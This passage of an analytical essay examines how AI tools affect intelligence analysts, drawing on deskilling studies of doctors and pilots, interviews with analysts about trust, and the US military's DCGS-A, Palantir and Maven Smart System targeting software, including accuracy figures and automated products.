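But the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a real loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the range of statistical uncertainty includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and an average of 17 months passed between the first and last phases, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some harm from the software. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Like the Polish study, the trial had no comparison group that never used AI.

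A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and found no decline in their unaided detection after the introduction of AI. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, treats this as reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched the research on AI and clinical reasoning and found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. That evidence is enough to take the danger seriously, but it does not show how large the loss of skill is or how long it lasts.

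### Which flying skills fade

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined how prolonged use of automation affects manual flying. Sixteen pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. With the autopilot off, they followed the computer's guidance by hand. When the guidance was off too, they had to work out where to go from their instruments. The Flight Safety Foundation's table of results gives the share of tasks in which they strayed significantly from the right speed, altitude or course.

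The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build and keep updating a picture of where they are, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". According to NASA slides that cite the study, well-learned hand-eye skills last without regular practice, but the ability to recall procedures and reason through steps does not.

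The study compared pilots' performance under different simulator conditions and did not measure decline over time. Pilots might make more errors without a map partly because navigating without one is harder, even for someone in full practice. The result still suggests that "skill" is too broad a category, since a pilot can look competent at the controls but be much less able to say where the aircraft is.

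### What carries over to analysts

These studies of skill loss tested doctors and pilots, not intelligence analysts, so they apply to intelligence only by analogy. The analogy is strongest for an imagery analyst who looks for vehicles in pictures that software has marked. Her task is much like a doctor's search for polyps, and the doctors' results give her some reason to worry about her vigilance when the software is down.

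An all-source analyst's work is more like the pilots' mental tasks than their manual ones. She has to keep a picture of the district in her head, remember which unit moved out in the spring, and notice when a report doesn't fit. If the pilots' pattern holds for analysts, she might still read individual reports competently but lose the ability to put them together without a map or a summary. Experiments with pilots can't establish this, because nobody knows many of the facts about a district, whereas an aircraft has one true position.

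The Polish doctors also continued to practise unaided, performing almost half of their examinations without AI after its introduction. An analyst whose images all arrive marked would get no such practice unless she asked for the originals, so the doctors' results could underestimate the effect on her skills. An agency could give her that practice by sending her some unmarked images every week.

Analysts differ even more from pilots and doctors in the feedback they get. A pilot who drifts off course can see it on the instruments, and a doctor can send a suspected adenoma to a laboratory, but an analyst may never learn whether her judgement was right. If she gets worse at judging what a building is used for, she and her manager may have no results that show it. Slow feedback would also make over-reliance harder to unlearn, because she could follow a wrong label for years without finding out.

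Doctors share part of this problem, since they rarely find out at once that they missed an adenoma. But their detection rates can be compared across many patients. If two doctors see similar patients and one finds adenomas far more often, the other is probably missing some, even though nobody knows which patients have them. An agency could similarly distribute old database entries at random among its analysts and count how many changes of use each one found. It would need a way to confirm those changes, because otherwise analysts could raise their scores by wrongly reporting that buildings had become clinics.

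Historical cases with known answers, such as the Ariane 501 failure, would be safer. An agency could give such cases to analysts before they receive a new tool and again a year later, with the tool switched off both times. An office still waiting for the tool could serve as a comparison group. The cases would have to be similar in difficulty and obscure enough that nobody remembered the answers. They would also have to include questions on which the evidence is old, planted or missing.

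A study of skill loss has to start before the tool arrives, because researchers can't measure how well an analyst worked without the tool after she has used it for a year. There is also no comparison group once every office has it.

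## Interviews and fieldwork with analysts

Before researchers can test whether a tool has caused analysts to lose a skill, they need to know which part of the job analysts learned it from. Experiments rarely reveal this, because researchers choose the task. Interviewers can ask analysts how they do their ordinary work, what they would like software to take over, and what made them stop trusting a tool.

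### What routine reports teach

For *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021), Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong interviewed seven analysts from British Defence Intelligence but excluded one whose role was very different. The other six each had several years' experience, and their subjects included cyber threats, shipping and terrorist groups.

The interviewer used the critical decision method, in which an expert recounts one real task from start to finish and explains what they noticed, considered and did. Experts often find it easier to remember a case than to state the rules they follow. Each video interview took 30 to 45 minutes. One researcher then grouped the statements into themes and drew a diagram of each analyst's reasoning, which the analyst checked.

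The table shows the six themes, how Hepenstal and colleagues think people learn each part of the work, and their examples of software that might help with it. A "customer" is the official or commander who will use the assessment.

| Part of the work | How analysts could learn it | Software that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that something needs analysis | Reading reports over a long period | Extracts names and links from reports and flags patterns |
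| Working out what the customer needs | Dealing with customers and refining their requests | Finds past reports that answered similar requests |
| Forming a first picture | Writing assessments and talking to colleagues | Predicts unrest from news and social media |
| Following lines of inquiry | Doing earlier analyses and talking to colleagues | Recommends lines of inquiry and explores them |
| Testing the conclusion | Getting comments from colleagues who review it | Argues against the analyst's hypothesis |
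| Presenting and defending it | Having to justify it when challenged | Writes the report in a suitable template |

The first row matters most because the rest of the work depends on it. One analyst described going through reports and separating what was fine from what was unusual or slightly different, until two things stood out. The analyst compared the job to that of a family doctor, who can recognise an ill patient partly because they see so many people with nothing seriously wrong.

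Another version of the paper applies this to entity extraction. Hepenstal and colleagues imagine software that fills a database from incoming reports, which would save the analyst the time she spends reading them. But without reading them, she would stop learning what is normal in her area and be worse at spotting anything unusual. They expect this to impair later steps too, such as deciding what to investigate first and realising that information is missing.

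Suppose a water lorry visits the old barracks every Monday. An analyst who reads the weekly patrol report would notice if one Monday the driver unloaded cardboard boxes at a side door. If the extraction software recorded only "lorry, barracks, Monday", that week's entry would look like all the others.

She could also learn things from a database that she wouldn't learn from reading. If the lorry stopped coming, a timeline would show a gap, but a tired reader might not notice that the report no longer mentioned it. Hepenstal and colleagues suggest adding visual aids to extraction so that the analyst can build up the same background knowledge, but they have not tested whether such aids work.

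The interviews support only part of the argument. They show that analysts recognise unusual events by comparing them with what they already know. It is plausible that analysts acquired this knowledge by reading routine reports, but this is largely the researchers' inference. The study did not compare reading reports with using an extraction tool, and all six analysts were already experienced, so they could show little about how a recruit learns today. The method also relies on analysts describing a memorable task, and most routine reports are not memorable.

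### Why analysts lose trust in a tool

American interviews focused more directly on AI. Stephen Dorton and Samantha Harper, who worked for the defence contractor Sonalysts, asked people with intelligence experience to describe an event that had made them gain or lose trust in an AI tool. Their paper *Trustable AI* (2021) reports nine such stories from naval intelligence, four about gaining trust and five about losing it. In all five stories of lost trust, people had not understood what the tool was doing, while only three involved errors or false alarms.

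In one case from the research, a tool misled its user while working as designed. On an aircraft carrier off Virginia, a junior sailor reported a dangerous aerial threat. The ship nearly went to battle stations before the officer in charge realised that the threat could not be in that area. The software was set to label each contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out, but the sailor didn't know this and took the label to mean that the threat was there. The officer lost trust in the whole section, which needed almost half the deployment to win it back.

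People who understood a tool's weaknesses could often work around them. A signals collector was happy to use software to find transmissions a person might have missed, but did not rely on it to identify them. This division of labour is sensible because a false alarm wastes a few minutes, while a wrong identification can end up in a report.

Dorton and Harper (2022), in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, again found explainability among the most prominent factors, along with the tool's performance. Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, re-examined the 30 incidents in the collection for the influence of other people. All three papers draw on the same research, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

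Dorton counted 27 cases in which other people's dealings with the AI affected a participant's trust. Seventeen happened before the participant had used it. Ten concerned whether users or subject experts had helped to develop the tool, and seven concerned the data other people had put into it. One participant complained that the analysts who labelled training data had to choose a label and could not record how confident they were or answer "I don't know".

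That complaint from inside the system supports the critics of pre-processed data. A labeller who was almost guessing would have produced the same label as one who was certain, and the software would have learned from both as if equally reliable.

In *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (2022), a British study for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Knack, Carter and Babuta found that explanations of machine learning have to suit the person who receives them. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, they consulted people with a stake in the subject and found that these explanations tended to focus on mathematics. An analyst looking at a picture of a barracks may have little use for a formula, but might want to know which marks in the picture led to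 the label and whether the software often confuses ambulances with lorries.

UKAuthority also reports that how analysts handle machine output depends heavily on context. It doesn't give the number of participants, so it's unclear how many analysts shared these views. Knack, the lead author, said the aim was an appropriate level of trust, which may mean less trust than an analyst has now.

Trust can also depend on things other than accuracy. *ELATE* (2024), a guide for people who design AI tools from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, quotes a user who said that a sleeker interface would do more for their trust than the algorithm. Another had spent hours a day combing through reports, found it hard to get relevant information, and used the tool less. MITRE also warns that people will refuse or work around a tool they don't trust, however well it performs. The number of people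 who use a system is therefore poor evidence of its accuracy, since an agency could raise that number just by improving the interface.

Hepenstal's and Dorton's studies came out before ChatGPT's public release in November 2022. Their findings may apply differently to language models, which can produce a fluent reason for almost any answer, including a wrong one. An analyst who learned to distrust tools that gave no explanations might now trust a language model too readily because its answers always come with one.

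### What analysts would hand over

*SmartBook* interviewed ten analysts with government or military experience over two weeks about the help they wanted from AI. The analysts then worked through sample situations with drawings of a possible system, and could use search engines and ChatGPT. Nine of the ten thought AI would play a crucial part in improving their work, by making research more efficient, suggesting ideas and presenting information more clearly. They wanted the tool to follow their own way of working and to let them trace its output to the sources.

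The researchers concluded from these sessions that software should take over time-consuming jobs, such as preliminary research and choosing the questions a report should answer, so that analysts have more time for strategic analysis and decisions. But this would give software much of the work that Hepenstal and colleagues think analysts learn from.

The clearest conflict is over how to choose questions. One of the British analysts said that the right question depends on the task and the customer, and that you need to understand it very well. The analyst would go back to customers and ask what they were trying to do, what they didn't need to know and what they had already read. *SmartBook*'s software generates its questions from news articles, which can't show what a particular customer has already read.

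Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the analysts' work. *SmartBook* produces situation reports, regular accounts of a developing crisis that follow a fairly standard form, so many questions recur. The British analysts described more varied tasks. Experience also matters, because an analyst who has already read thousands of reports loses less by delegating the reading than a recruit who has read fifty.

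The ten American analysts disagreed about how closely to supervise the software. Four wanted a lot of control, from the choice of sources to the report's narrative. The other six preferred to let it work and then check the result, much as they would review a junior colleague's work. Most judged an AI system by the same criteria as a person, such as dependability and transparent reasoning, and did not hold it to a higher standard.

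Reviewers usually become competent by starting as junior colleagues and having senior people correct their drafts. If software writes all the first drafts, the office loses the job that trains its future reviewers. The reassuring comparison between software and a junior colleague leaves out this loss of training.

A separate test seemed to support light supervision. An expert analyst edited *SmartBook*'s summaries until they were acceptable, removing less than 2.5% of the text and spending most of the effort on adding evidence. This suggests that the drafts contained few errors that the editor could see, but someone who starts from a finished draft may not think of questions it leaves out. In the interviews, the people asking about AI were also building an AI tool, so participants may have held back criticism to be polite.

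### Who answers for the assessment

The British analysts kept a record of their sources, assumptions and caveats partly to protect themselves. One wanted to have an answer if somebody came back "a month later, or 3 years later" and asked the reason for an assessment's conclusion. Colleagues tested the reasoning before an assessment went out, sometimes with one playing devil's advocate. An analyst can prepare for such challenges if she chose the evidence herself, but if software merged the source reports or dropped some of them, she may be unable to explain why one is missing, and she still has to answer for the assessment.

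Police investigators have similar reasons for caution. *Communication Analysis through Visual Analytics* (Fischer, Dennig and colleagues, 2021) reports informal interviews with eight experts from European police forces, who had between 10 and more than 30 years' experience. The experts strongly preferred interactive visual tools and welcomed relief from laborious work. But they were wary of using models they couldn't inspect, except as a source of hints, because they might be unable to prove where a finding came from or meet their legal obligations. Military analysts may feel this pressure less, because intelligence assessments seldom have to stand up in court, as police evidence often does.

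The same investigators often followed hunches and struggled to explain their reasoning. People therefore ask software for explanations that they can't always give themselves. The demand is still reasonable, since a colleague can question an investigator about a hunch and learn something from even incomplete answers.

In *The impact of AI on intelligence analysis*, Vogel, Reid and colleagues (2021) consider accountability, collaboration, the transparency of algorithms and management. These concerns can conflict. For example, the software in Hepenstal's table that recommends lines of inquiry would learn from earlier analysts' behaviour, so it would have to record what they searched for and opened. The record could help an analyst explain her conclusion, but it would also let her manager count her unproductive searches, and she might then stop making unusual ones. Secrecy also hinders collaboration,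 since an engineer without the right clearance can't read the reports that the software got wrong. In a more recent chapter, Vogel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Intelligence Analysis*, argues that such human factors need attention before anyone designs the tools.

The people who receive intelligence also affect who is accountable for it. One of Dorton's participants was on a team that took a month or longer to work out an answer. An AI tool produced a figure sooner, and by the time the team finished, people had "latched on" to that figure, which was wrong. The team offered a range, which its readers found less satisfying, and had to ask them to tell their own bosses about the mistake. If no analyst had assessed the AI's figure, this was a bypass, and the analysts had to undo it.

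CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) examines whether senior decision-makers could judge the limits and uncertainty of assessments that relied partly or wholly on machine learning. Even if an analyst understands a tool's weaknesses, a minister who isn't told about them may misjudge the assessment. The researchers worked with British intelligence agencies, assessment bodies and other government departments over seven months in 2023 and 2024.

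### Colleagues who miss the machine's errors

Two cases in Dorton's collection concern deskilling. In both, the participant lost trust in an AI tool because colleagues had come to depend on it and no longer learned or kept up the knowledge needed to notice its errors. One said that the experts "don't have to think critically about doing it" any more. These accounts come from people who did intelligence work, unlike the studies of doctors and pilots.

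The interviews are still accounts of colleagues' skills, and nobody had tested those colleagues before the tool arrived. Experienced staff often think that standards have fallen, with or without new software. An interview can establish that someone saw colleagues miss errors and blamed the tool. To find out whether the colleagues' judgement got worse, researchers would need to test it before and after the tool arrived, which the studies of doctors only partly managed to do.

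Two cases in 30 also don't show that about 7% of analysts have seen deskilling, because almost every participant described just one incident. Someone who had watched colleagues lose skill might have told a more dramatic story instead. People also have trouble noticing their own loss of skill. The analysts who searched for the causes of the Ariane 501 failure didn't know which important documents they had missed, and an analyst who has lost the sense of what is normal would have the same difficulty. Interviews could therefore understate the problem as easily as exaggerate it.

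Official involvement in these studies may affect what gets published. Britain's Ministry of Defence provided the analysts for Hepenstal's study, the US Army helped to fund Dorton's, and officials cleared his papers for release. There is no sign that anyone removed an awkward finding, and several of the published comments are unflattering. But a vivid example of a current system failing would probably be the hardest kind of finding to publish.

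The interviews are more useful for deciding what to test. The colonoscopy studies counted how often doctors found a known kind of growth, and an agency could count how often analysts found vehicles in the same way. But that would not test the ability the British analysts described, which is noticing unprompted that something ordinary has changed. A better test would give analysts several weeks of dull reports on one district, some to read in full and some as database entries, and then change a routine detail, such as the Monday delivery, without telling them.

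## Tests and records of American systems in use

Only an agency could run such a test, because outsiders have neither the reports nor the analysts. American forces mostly publish results on whether their intelligence software works at all and how fast a unit can find targets with it.

### An official system and its unofficial rival

The US Army built the Distributed Common Ground System–Army (DCGS-A) to bring imagery, intercepts, human reports and maps into one network. In principle, an analyst at any headquarters could search everything the Army held about a district and show the results on a map or link chart.

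The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether equipment works in the hands of ordinary troops. In 2012 that office judged DCGS-A not operationally effective, not operationally suitable and not survivable. An effective system lets a unit do its job, a suitable one is reliable and soldiers can learn to run it, and a survivable one withstands attack, which for a computer network mainly means hacking. The Army removed the part that handled top-secret material, and the Pentagon approved the reduced version that December. The verdict covered the whole system, so it is not evidence of how much the system's faults affected analysts' conclusions.

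By then, units in Afghanistan had been asking for other software for about two years. In 2010 Major General Michael Flynn, the senior American intelligence officer there, sent an urgent request for a better analysis platform and warned that his analysts lacked the tools to use the information they had. Many units wanted software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that Drew Cukor, later the head of Maven, helped to introduce it in Afghanistan in 2011, and that it had 250 users within eight weeks. They used it to combine different kinds of data, such as fingerprints and weather patterns, that might help explain how the Taliban made roadside bombs. At one point it showed that American forces had raided the same place at least 20 times.

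Each raid presumably had its own report, and an analyst who read only one would not have learned about the other 19. Visual analytics was supposed to make discoveries like this possible. But Cukor was also one of Palantir's champions, and the number of users shows only that the software was popular. Army officials objected that the software was proprietary and shared data poorly with the official network. If they were right, an analyst in another unit who searched DCGS-A might never have found the pattern.

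In 2016 Palantir sued the Army over its plan to pay for developing a new version of DCGS-A. The US Court of Federal Claims ruled that October that the Army had broken procurement law by not properly examining whether a commercial product could meet its needs. The judge did not have to decide whose software led to better intelligence. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2018, and in 2019 the Army chose Palantir for part of the programme.

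An analyst can start a private spreadsheet without asking anyone, but Palantir's software, the workaround here, needed money, servers and permission to connect to classified data. Analysts who wanted it had to persuade a commander, who had to persuade headquarters. They had some influence over their tools, but it depended on other people's support and eventually on the company's lawyers.

Palantir's software has since become the official platform. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports the Pentagon AI chief's claim that Palantir's Maven Smart System (MSS) has replaced "six, eight, ten" military data-analysis systems. That should spare analysts a lot of copying between screens. It also leaves them with fewer alternatives if they come to distrust MSS, as some of their predecessors distrusted DCGS-A.

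### From flickering marks to a single platform

Project Maven began in April 2017 because American forces were recording far more drone video than they could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes a case from that time in which five people stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot.

Maven's staff sent their first detectors to Somalia before the end of the year. Katrina Manson told Hendrix that the software assessed each frame of video separately, so the mark on a lorry blinked on and off if the software detected it in one frame and missed it in the next. It also marked everything it could, and the analysts found it so distracting that they soon stopped using it. According to Kraus, the operators disconnected it.

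Someone who understood the analysts' work then joined them and helped to adjust the software. One question was whether to mark a person with an outlined box or a solid blob. A blob could cover whatever the person was carrying on his shoulder, so an analyst might not see a weapon. Later, during a live raid, a detector found someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the people watching had seen. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections at this stage were wrong.

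The analysts in Somalia could reject the software because its faults were obvious. If it had steadily marked the wrong object with high confidence, they would have found the error much harder to notice and might have kept using it.

In the early years, users saw Maven's marks in whatever program they already used for drone video. Cukor wanted a single map on which a commander could see every kind of intelligence and choose a target. He hoped Google would build it, but Google did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir then developed what became MSS.

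*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes Maven Smart System (MSS) from the wider Maven programme. The programme includes the detectors, while MSS displays their output together with many other feeds. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. An accuracy figure for "Maven" may therefore cover only one detector and none of the other feeds an analyst sees.

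The Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September, after the war with Iran had begun. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October. Many of the new users are probably not intelligence analysts, since ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* describes the system's spread into logistics, supply chains and budgeting.

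In March 2026 the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered the Pentagon to make MSS a permanent programme with its own budget line, and to transfer oversight of it from NGA, the imagery agency, to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. In November, Newsroom America carried the announcement that this office had become the Super Intelligence Office.

Most public knowledge of how people use MSS comes from Manson's reporting. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. Reviews of Manson's book and interviews with her draw on the same reporting, so they don't corroborate one another. Kraus also says officials may sometimes have given her a curated view, although he considers her account neutral and says she often sets out conflicting perspectives.

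### Language models behind the map

Language models do a different job in MSS from detectors. Manson told Bateman that language models are speeding up the processes that lead to a decision, rather than finding targets in images. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, told Manson that they can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. He also said they can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop possible courses of action.

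Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes several of these tools. Maven Threads answers questions about documents that a user uploads. Maven Agent Studio has assistants that can access an organisation's information, and Maven Logic lets people who can't program build new functions on top of a language model.

These tools automate some of the later work in the sensemaking loop. A model's report that vehicles gather at the old barracks every Monday depends on a choice of which detections belong together and what counts as a pattern. To check the report, an analyst has to look at the individual detections, which still contain any detector errors.

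One proposed safeguard is to have the model check its own answer before the user sees it. Manson told Burnett and Kelly (2026), of the broadcaster NPR, that she had heard this kind of error can be controlled fairly well, but thought it needed continual testing. Because the model is not an independent source when it checks its own answer, it may misread a report again if it misread it the first time.

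The model may also change. Anthropic's Claude had powered the language functions of MSS, but in 2026 the company refused a contract that allowed "any lawful use" because it wanted to keep its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which requires vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. If another company's model replaces Claude, analysts could keep the same screen, but what they had learned about Claude's mistakes might no longer apply.

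### Accepting and rejecting a detection

An analyst using the Maven Smart System (MSS) can watch video from a drone overhead on the same map that shows intercepts and earlier reports. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, the system outlines potential targets in yellow and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue.

The yellow outline is weak because it combines a finding, that there is a vehicle in the yard, with a judgement about whose it is and what it does. The clinic gets a blue outline only if someone has entered it as a protected site, so a user could take a missing blue outline to mean that someone has checked whether the building is protected.

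People can check the labels that the detectors produce. A user can then select a detected object as a target and compare the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or weapon that could reach it. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same platform. In practice, an analyst might check the label and an officer might make the later choices.

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early exercise in North Carolina in 2020. Software identified a decommissioned tank in satellite images, and soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, confirmed the choice when prompted. The system then sent a message to a rocket launcher. This was an easy case because a tank is easy to recognize and the Army had presumably put it there. The barracks would be harder because the picture doesn't contain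 the answer.

Manson found that MSS's developers counted six points in the decision cycle at which a human took part. When she reported in 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing people at three of these points, and at one of the six the human was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike, but that is little evidence of who did the analysis.

The number of human steps could fall further. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that Palantir representatives, in conversations in May 2026, described a version in which a person approves a target and software handles the connections from sensor to weapon. Palantir's UK defence lead said the armed forces decide how much to automate, within legal limits.

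Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but later came round to it. He told her that he was agreeing with one suggestion after another: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media (2026) adds that he had little insight into why the software had flagged each object.

This looks like automation bias, but the story leaves out how many of the suggestions were wrong and how many of the wrong ones he rejected. The Army might be able to find out, because Manson has heard that the system tags every piece of data and lets people trace it afterwards. If it also records each click, a reviewer could count how often users reject a detection and measure how long they look at one before accepting it.

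### What 60% correct could mean

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg article by Manson. Human analysts identified objects correctly about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. In bad conditions, such as snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

A figure of 60% could mean that Maven found 60 of every 100 tanks, or that 60 of every 100 objects it marked as tanks really were tanks. The first figure doesn't show how many other objects Maven wrongly marked as tanks, and the second doesn't show how many tanks it missed. A commander would need both figures, because missing a tank and marking something else as a tank lead to different mistakes.

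If the figures describe the share of tanks found, the number an analyst finds with the software depends heavily on how she uses it. The last row of the table assumes that she and the software miss tanks independently of each other, and that she recognises any tank the software points out.

| How the analyst works | Tanks found out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Searches every image herself | 84 |
| Has time to search only one image in ten | about 8 |
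| Accepts the correct marks and looks no further | 60 |
| Searches every image, then checks the marks for any she missed | about 94 |

The software would therefore be a poor substitute for a careful analyst with enough time, but a great improvement on one who can't look at most of the images. An analyst who also uses the software gets the best results, but takes even longer than one working alone. The figure of 94 is also too optimistic, since snow or camouflage that hides a tank from the software may well hide it from a person too.

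The war in Ukraine exposed the detectors to conditions they had not been trained for. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, mentions snow and Russian tanks with their turrets blown off. Training one algorithm could require 10,000 accurately labelled images. In 2021 and 2022, Maven's staff reduced more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Bateman and Manson describe how the Americans gathered new satellite images and retrained algorithms overnight.

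*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed MSS, reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. In other cases they switched off algorithms that had lost accuracy. This is good evidence that users can overrule a tool, but they could do so only because they still looked at the images closely enough to see that the marks were wrong.

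There appears to be no newer public figure comparing Maven's accuracy with that of analysts. CSIS writes that the system has improved dramatically "by all accounts" but gives no error rate. Any test results may well be classified, so the lack of published figures does not show that accuracy has stayed the same. However, outsiders cannot confirm the improvement or tell whether the gap between 60% and 84% has closed.

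Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. The article, published in collaboration with the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

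If Barakat's account is right, the detector correctly identified a vehicle on the road, but people misjudged who was in it. A higher rate of correct detections would not have prevented that error, and could lead to more such errors if a commander were shown more vehicles in the middle of a raid. One case can't establish whether Maven raised or lowered the number of civilian deaths overall; researchers would need to compare similar operations with and without it.

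### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco is also the source of the most quoted claim about MSS, that in the Scarlet Dragon exercises a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the American cell for urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many consider it the most efficient in American military history.

The comparison doesn't define "performance". The context suggests that the word means output, because General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by targeting efficiency. Probasco left out details of the system because American forces were still using it. The comparison doesn't show whether the 20 people chose the right targets as often as the earlier cell did, or noticed as many reasons to hold back.

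The conditions also differed. The cell in Iraq worked in a real war, while the exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, with no civilians living among them and no enemy trying to deceive the analysts. The headcounts may not cover the same jobs either. At least 21 companies helped build the software, and their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises. If the 2,000 include people who prepared information for the cell, a fair count for MSS should include the people who do that work now.

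The claim has become firmer as others have repeated it. Probasco wrote that the Iraq cell benefited from more than 2,000 staff, whereas Tom's Hardware refers to a "2,000-person cell". CSIS quotes the original passage and calls it the most striking public measure of productivity gains, which is fair if productivity doesn't include accuracy. Elsewhere, CSIS goes further and states that MSS can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgement, but it offers no measurement of either.

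Most other published figures also count output, and they are easy to confuse because the number 1,000 recurs but measures different things. According to Tom's Hardware, former NGA director Frank Whitworth claimed that Maven can generate 1,000 recommendations an hour. GZERO Media reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models, and 5,000 with them. CSIS counts more than 1,000 targets that American forces struck in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

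Even the strikes don't show how much difference the software made. Central Command has confirmed that AI tools sped up some of its processes from days or hours to seconds. But Manson told Hendrix that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". It also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were available, and planners may have chosen many of the targets long before. A total also wouldn't reveal an error such as the missile strike on a school in Minab that day, which Livingstone (2026) describes in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*.

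### Whether analysts gain time to think

Maven's developers argue that speed helps judgement. Cukor said in 2026 that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only about 3% analysing it. If that is roughly right, an analyst working a 40-hour week had about 72 minutes for analysis, and software that halved the gathering time would increase that to more than 20 hours.

She would have those hours only if the rest of the job stayed the same. The Army could use the time saved to employ fewer people, as the exercises did, or to handle more targets. Probasco reports that Army leaders hoped for units that could make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. If 20 people shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per target. That might be enough time to assess a tank in an open field, but an analyst could not find and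 read a local newspaper article about the clinic in that time.

The average time per decision may be misleading, because quick decisions on the obvious cases could leave ten minutes for the barracks. But someone would first have to recognise the barracks as a difficult case, and neither an old database entry nor a yellow outline would show that.

In November 2026, Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser to the Army's intelligence staff, said that automatic target recognition had proved its value and lifted a huge burden from analysts (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). But he said that automated analysis was continually overpromised and "doesn't exist today" in the intelligence community.

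Damchik also praised how quickly models learn to recognise targets, a skill that analysts used to spend days or months teaching themselves and each other. This speed may be a benefit for detecting vehicles, but Bainbridge and the researchers who interviewed British analysts feared that people would lose this kind of training. There is no public sign that the Army has measured analysts' unaided skill before and after they began using MSS.

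### Intelligence products that no analyst has checked

In the Maven Smart System, a person clicks "accept" on a detection before it becomes a target. In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency began to send out some intelligence products without that step, marking them with a "machine-generated GEOINT" border. Freedberg reported in Breaking Defense that software fills in a standard template for these products and distributes them automatically.

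This is the clearest case of bypass, and MSS can produce a milder form. Manson calls MSS an intelligence-infused platform for operators, the people who plan and carry out military action. According to Probasco, the Army first assigned a military intelligence brigade to Maven, but Cukor found a more interested partner in the artillery officers of the 18th Airborne Corps. Money and technology intended for intelligence analysis went to targeting instead, which caused friction between the two communities. An artillery officer who accepts a detection still exercises judgement, but may lack an analyst's training or knowledge of the district.

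NGA appears to have published little about what fills the template, but one of its contracts suggests the likely material. Taylor (2025), in *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*, reports that the satellite company Maxar will supply automated detections of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars, as well as trends and anomalies, from many sites around the world. NGA requires them within hours of the image being taken. These detections support the agency's own analysis, so they are not the products with the border. But a machine-made product could easily consist of an object, a place and a time, as these detections do.

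Poulson reports in *The next year of AI target analysis* that Trey Treadwell, an NGA official, said at an event in January 2025 that the agency had begun to integrate Maven significantly into its own systems only months earlier. NGA had been responsible for Maven since January 2023, but the original software ran on a different classified network. Military commands had used Maven for years by then, but NGA's own analysts had much less time to learn where it made errors before some of its output began to go out without their involvement.

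The best argument for these products is that the alternative is often no product. Maxar's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Keeping up with that one company's images would therefore take about 31,000 analysts. Maxar also sells automated detection, so it has an interest in overstating the workload, but even a tenth of that number would be far too many. A commander may reasonably prefer an unchecked report of a missile launcher this morning to a checked one tomorrow, when the launcher has gone.

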